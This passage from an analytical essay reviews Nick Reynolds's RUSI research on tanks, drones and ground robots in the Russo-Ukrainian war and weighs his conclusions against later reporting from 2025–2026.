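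Ukraine never assembled that force on that front. Western vehicles arrived late and were of many types, and Russia used the months of delay to lay minefields and dig several lines of defence. Many of the attacking brigades were new, with only a few months' training. Ukraine also divided its effort between the south and the area around Bakhmut in the east. An attack in the south was widely expected, so it had little chance of achieving surprise. When vehicles stopped at a minefield, Russian drones could find them and direct artillery, missiles and helicopters against them.

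Watling and Reynolds had warned of several of these weaknesses in July 2022, when they wrote that Ukraine had too few trained staff officers to coordinate battalions and brigades, and that a mixture of donated equipment was becoming a "logistical nightmare". More drones would not have solved either problem. The original plan might not have worked even with everything it called for, since 12 well-equipped brigades would still have had to cross the same minefields under observation.

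### Small drones and artillery by 2025

In 2022 Watling and Reynolds wrote about drones mainly as a way of finding targets for artillery. During 2024 the FPV drone became one of Ukraine's main weapons, partly because the country was short of shells. In February 2025 they estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

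Between 60% and 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilot. Jamming stopped many of them, and bad weather, technical faults and lost radio signals stopped others. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it. On these figures, fewer than 20 of every 100 drones launched at armoured vehicles would destroy one, even on a good part of the front. Ukraine could accept this because the drones were cheap and it had many of them. They were also much more effective against infantry.

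The 60–70% share refers to equipment losses, so it does not mean that drones caused the same proportion of Russian casualties. Drones also film their own strikes, which makes their successes easier to count than those of shells fired from several kilometres away. And several weapons may contribute to one loss. If a mine breaks a tank's track and an FPV drone burns the tank out an hour later, the drone may get the credit, even though the mine made the tank a much easier target by stopping it.

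The National's *West poorly equipped for future drone wars* (2025) reported that Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day by late 2025. That was almost as many as it had been losing in a month in spring 2023, though use and losses are different measures, because FPV drones are also destroyed when they hit their targets. The newspaper also reported that Britain had received 6,000 FPV drones so far that year, fewer than Ukraine used in a day. China supplied around 80% of the world's quadcopters and many of the motors and sensors that other manufacturers needed.

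Even at this scale, Watling and Reynolds did not think drones could replace artillery. A gun can fire in fog or high wind, and a jammer cannot stop an unguided shell. Artillery can also break up an attack faster than a series of pilots flying one drone at a time. The two weapons are most effective together. The November 2022 report had described how Ukrainian troops could locate a jammer by its signal and shell the area with ordinary ammunition. The shells did not have to hit the jammer, because if its crew packed up and moved, drones could fly there until it was working again.

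## His 2023 paper on tanks and ground robots, and his comments to the press

Reynolds wrote *Heavy Armoured Forces in Future Combined Arms Warfare* alone, and RUSI published it in December 2023, after heavy tank losses on both sides in Ukraine had revived an old argument about whether armies still need tanks. Reynolds thought the British Army still needed them, because heavy armour lets a force keep moving while in contact with the enemy. He accepted that individual tanks were becoming more vulnerable, and wanted the army to change how it designs, supports and repairs them.

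He describes the study as primarily theoretical. He surveyed the existing literature, spoke to soldiers, watched exercises and drew on his fieldwork in Ukraine, where he interviewed officers of the 1st Tank Brigade in April 2023. He did not assume that Russia would keep fighting as badly as it had in 2022, because he expected it to learn from its failures and rebuild.

### The case for heavy armour

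Reynolds compares forces by their mobility, firepower and protection, which designers have to trade off against each other in every vehicle. A tank can advance under fire, although lighter vehicles can be quicker on roads and a guided missile can be deadlier than a tank's gun. Artillery fragments shred tyres more easily than they break tracks, a stabilised gun lets the crew shoot accurately on the move, and the armour absorbs hits that would stop a lighter vehicle. These qualities matter most when an attacker has broken through a line and needs to push on before the defender can close the gap.

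Infantry with anti-tank missiles did great damage to Russian armour at Irpin, outside Kyiv, in 2022. Reynolds visited the battlefield and thought the battle a poor guide to other wars, because forest and marsh restricted the Russian vehicles and the Russians had planned badly. Attacking with missiles is harder than defending with them. Troops in light vehicles generally have to drive to within about 3 km of the enemy, get out and approach on foot with the few missiles they can carry. Ukrainian officers told him that heat shielding on Russian T-90 tanks could prevent a Javelin missile from locking on until the operator was well within range of the tank's gun.

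Reynolds thought drones had the same limits as earlier aircraft, which could destroy forces far behind the front but could not hold ground, and that tanks would still need protection from drones. In a US Army computer exercise in 2020, a division shot down some enemy drones, but too few to matter. Attacking the drones' ground control stations looked more promising, but the division had lost much of its ground force by the time it organised this. He concluded that armies should hunt the people and equipment behind the drones, and put more effort into decoys and deception.

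Reynolds wanted designers to put mobility ahead of protection rather than add more armour. Western tanks already weigh 60 to 70 tonnes, and above about 80 they become impractical for most tasks. Active protection systems, which shoot down or misdirect incoming projectiles, need a lot of power, give off radar signals and soon run out of ammunition. He still advised against copying Russia's lighter, simpler tanks, because Western crews were more likely to survive a hit and their vehicles were more likely to be repairable.

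Repair largely determines how long an armoured force lasts. Soviet research from the Second World War and after found that, in an operation of 15 to 20 days, tank losses averaged 82% of starting strength, counting some tanks more than once, but 70% of those losses were repairable. A retreating force usually had to abandon its damaged tanks. Workshops near the front are now easy targets, and Ukraine does most of its repairs up to 300 km away. Reynolds wanted designs that let crews fix as much as possible themselves.

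This is one reason he considered training and driving practice "more important than any technological advance". He did not compare, say, well-trained crews in old tanks with novices in new ones, so the ranking is his judgement. It is convincing for maintenance and for using terrain to avoid detection, but less so for protection, since skill does little for a crew once a missile is diving at the thin roof armour.

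### The alternative of a lighter force

Reynolds concedes that the British Army could still fight a major war without many tanks. A smaller, lighter force could spread out, find the enemy with drones and other sensors, and destroy much of it with artillery and missiles before the two sides met. It would need less fuel, be easier to deploy and present fewer large targets. He also calls this force "more autonomous", by which he seems to mean that its units could act on their own, not that its machines would steer themselves.

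He replies that such a force would struggle to attack. Small units do not have the headquarters staff to coordinate many sensors and weapons, and giving every unit its own set would be expensive and inefficient. If they met a competent armoured force at close range, they would lose more people and vehicles. He cites a RAND study of medium-weight armour, which found that such armour did worse against competent heavy forces unless it had close air support and dominant artillery, or the enemy used its tanks badly.

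Supporters of the lighter force could answer that dominant artillery is what they are proposing. The disagreement is therefore about how reliably sensors and long-range weapons will work against an enemy trying to blind and jam them. Drawing on American experience in the Second World War, Reynolds worries that an army will choose a weaker vehicle because it expects good support, then find that support inadequate in battle. That is a good reason to keep some tanks as insurance, but it does not determine how many the army should buy.

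### Ground robots and artificial intelligence

Reynolds also considered whether an uncrewed ground vehicle could take over the tank's role. A remotely driven vehicle depends on a data link that an enemy can jam or hack, while a self-driving one needs software mature enough to make it useful. He thought both would work best with people nearby to manage them, and those people would need protection.

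A tank crew can also change tasks without waiting for different equipment. On a single patrol it might scout, attack, hold a position, take prisoners, give first aid to civilians and repair its own vehicle. Reynolds admitted that the crew would do some of these tasks poorly, but thought this variety would be hard for a robot to match. He concluded that robots would complement tanks. They could carry extra sensors and missile defences that would otherwise add to the tank's weight, and operators could control them from supporting armoured vehicles.

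The comparison is a little unfair to robots because it compares one robot with one tank. An army could instead buy several cheap robots, each built for a single task, and accept that it would lose many of them. Reynolds was right that no robot could replace a tank and its crew, but robots can take over some of a tank's tasks.

He proposed using AI mainly to help reduce the tank commander's workload. The commander of a Challenger 2, the British Army's current tank, directs the crew, works the radio and may also command other tanks. With the hatches closed, the commander sees little, and the turret may be pointing in a different direction from the hull. More sensors could add to the workload. A radar that detects moving vehicles, for example, also picks up clutter, and AI could only partly automate identifying each signal.

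Reynolds suggested that attached specialists or a higher headquarters should run such sensors and pass the results down, with AI helping keep the commander from being overwhelmed. This eases the problem of trust he described in 2020, because somebody with more time can check the output first. It also makes the commander depend on a data link, which was one of Reynolds's objections to remote-controlled robots.

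### How the tank argument has fared

The best later evidence on tanks comes from Watling's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025). Watling is Reynolds's regular co-author and studied some of Ukraine's better units, so this is not a fully independent test. Ukrainian surveillance detected 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Russia had stopped using tanks routinely and was saving them for deliberate attacks.

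Ukrainian brigades still had about a company of tanks each, and their commanders valued them. In small groups, tanks helped infantry clear enemy positions and drew fire away from them. One platoon had used the same four captured Russian tanks for over a year, although they took two to twelve hits in each operation. This supports Reynolds's claim that tanks remain useful. But Watling found that large armoured formations had become extremely difficult to supply, which weakens the case for using tanks in large breakthroughs, the role Reynolds thought especially suited them.

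Reynolds's emphasis on mobility and repair has held up well, since Ukrainian officers wanted both. His preference for Western designs looks weaker. Crews liked the protection of Western tanks, but Ukrainians generally thought the tanks were too heavy and hard to repair, and commanders found that the number available soon fell. A British force with its own mechanics and plenty of spare parts might do better.

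### What ground robots now do

Reynolds treated ground robots mainly as something to experiment with, but Ukraine now uses them on a large scale. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives official figures of 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. In one army corps, robots handled about 80% of front-line supply, according to a battalion commander cited in *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (EconoTimes). Even in the units that use robots most, about 19 in every 20 tasks are supply or evacuation (Farr, *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, 2026). Most of this work was never a tank's job, so it does not contradict Reynolds, but his paper gives little idea of how important it would become.

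The data link has been less of an obstacle than Reynolds suggested. Watling found operators driving robots from the rear of the brigade's area, with a video delay that could reach two seconds. At 15 km/h a robot travels about 8 metres in that time, which a careful driver can usually allow for, whereas the pilot of a much faster FPV drone would probably crash. Reynolds was right that robots need people near the front, since a maintenance team still had to be dug in further forward, but the drivers can be much further back.

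Robots are also easy to destroy. A Ukrainian commander quoted by Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*, said that robots which once lasted 12 to 15 missions now lasted three or four near Kupiansk, because of FPV drones and mines. If robots lasted only that long everywhere, Ukraine would have lost between 6,000 and 8,400 of them on August's missions, compared with about 2,000 at the earlier rate.

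Figures for Russian losses are less reliable. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also reports the Ukrainian General Staff's separate count of only 3,213 since 2022. Some of the robots hit may have survived, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about both numbers.

Reynolds's conclusion has held up best in combat. In November 2026 Russian sources reported an attack near Lyman by 28 robots carrying grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosives, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Axe (2026) writes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that no soldiers took part and that Russian drones defeated the attack. He thinks the defeat will matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of robots. He may be right that a later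 attack will get through, but somebody would then have to hold the captured ground.

Robots have already taken Russian prisoners, a task Reynolds gave as an example of a crew's versatility. Members of a Ukrainian unit told Reuters that their machines had done this, according to InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026). A remotely driven machine can lead away a soldier who wants to surrender, though it would have trouble with one who was badly wounded or changed his mind.

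### Machines that steer and attack by themselves

Software can now handle some of the driving. In November 2026 a Ukrainian unit reported that a robot had covered almost 20 km with nobody steering. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to make a three-dimensional map (Mukhina 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). Since the crew didn't have to steer, they watched for mines and Russian drones. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports a longer operation that the manufacturer calls a world first.

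Reynolds's objection that the software was immature is therefore weaker now for supply runs. It still applies to the work tanks do, because an attacking vehicle cannot count on having a recent map of its route and has to decide what to do when the enemy reacts.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an alleged test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, about six months after Reynolds's paper. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, made the claim, which Kyiv has not confirmed.

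If the report is true, jamming the control link would not have stopped those drones. The report does not show how well they distinguished soldiers from civilians, or how often they missed. A year later, drone operators told Watling that they preferred to steer by video whenever they could, because automatic lock-on made their drones much less effective against most targets. Lock-on was more useful against targets with a regular outline, such as antennas. A drone that explodes on its first target also needs far less judgement than a vehicle that has to fight all day alongside friendly troops.

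Some Ukrainian commanders expect robots to replace many soldiers. Andriy Biletsky, who commands the Third Army Corps, told Reuters that he planned to replace about a third of its front-line fighters by the end of 2026. RUSI's *Integrating Tactical UAVs into the Infantry Battalion*, which Watling and Robert Tollast published in November 2026, rejects the idea that drones will let armies need fewer people. Drones need operators, mechanics, supplies and protection, and infantry still have to take and hold ground.

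Both could be right, since a corps can move soldiers out of the trenches and still need them as drivers and mechanics. Watling and Tollast recommend cheap, reliable robots for the last stretch of a supply route, and expect armies to lose them often. Their paper is about infantry battalions, but its advice to combine crewed and uncrewed equipment resembles what Reynolds recommended for tanks.

### Comments to the press

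In 2022, Reynolds was pessimistic about arming Ukraine for a counter-offensive. He told the *Observer*, in *How British ‘tank-busters’ are helping Ukraine halt Russian attack*, that Ukrainian troops might not be able to use or integrate some Western equipment, and that Russia might capture it. He said training would take time, and NATO countries would have to choose between bringing Ukrainians to their own territory and sending instructors into a war zone. He thought the work should have started before the invasion.

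NATO countries were more willing than these remarks suggested, training large numbers of Ukrainians on their own territory and later supplying Western tanks. But the 2023 offensive showed that Reynolds was right about the practical difficulties.

His best-known figure on the speed of the war appeared in Reuters' *UK firm supports Ukrainian armed forces in drone tech race* (2024), where he said there was "maybe a six week learning cycle on the battlefield". That would mean eight or nine rounds of adaptation a year, so an army that took a year to approve a new jammer might receive it after the threat it was designed to counter had disappeared. Reynolds did not explain how he arrived at six weeks, and "maybe" suggests a rough estimate. The pace probably also varies by component, since engineers can change a drone's radio frequency more quickly than a tank's engine.

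Newspapers also quote conclusions that Reynolds shares with Watling, including one that RUSI reproduces on its page *Armoured Manoeuvre*: "it must be doubted whether existing concepts of armoured manoeuvre will remain ...". His solo work shows, though, that he wants armies to keep tanks but use them differently. In a commentary, *The British Army Should Seek to Retain an Armoured Capability*, he urged Britain to keep heavy armour in some form and warned of strategic consequences if it failed to do so at scale.

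He has since applied similar reasoning to helicopters. In *Air Manoeuvre Forces in European Large-Scale Combat Operations*, Watling, Tollast and Reynolds (2026) argue that moving troops by air could become more important as ground movement gets harder, despite the growing danger to the aircraft. They recommend sending drones and other uncrewed weapons ahead to find and attack air defences, and using more drones to supply the troops after they land. They also recommend giving the troops wire-guided FPV drones and missiles, which an enemy cannot jam by radio.

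### Who reads and uses the work

Members of the British and Australian armies read his earlier work. In 2024, the German strategic studies journal *SIRIUS* covered the tank paper in *Ergebnisse internationaler strategischer Studien*, its regular survey of research from other countries, under the heading of lessons from the war in Ukraine.

Others have reached similar conclusions about tanks, perhaps independently. Major Laurence Thomson of the British Army argues in *Heavy metal a must for British Army’s ‘playlist’* that the tank is not obsolete but that its tactical role must change. *Principles of Modern Tank Design*, a *RUSI Journal* article, also defends the tank, but proposes different designs for different roles. Each tank would be better at its own job but would lose some of the versatility on which Reynolds based his case against replacing tanks with robots.
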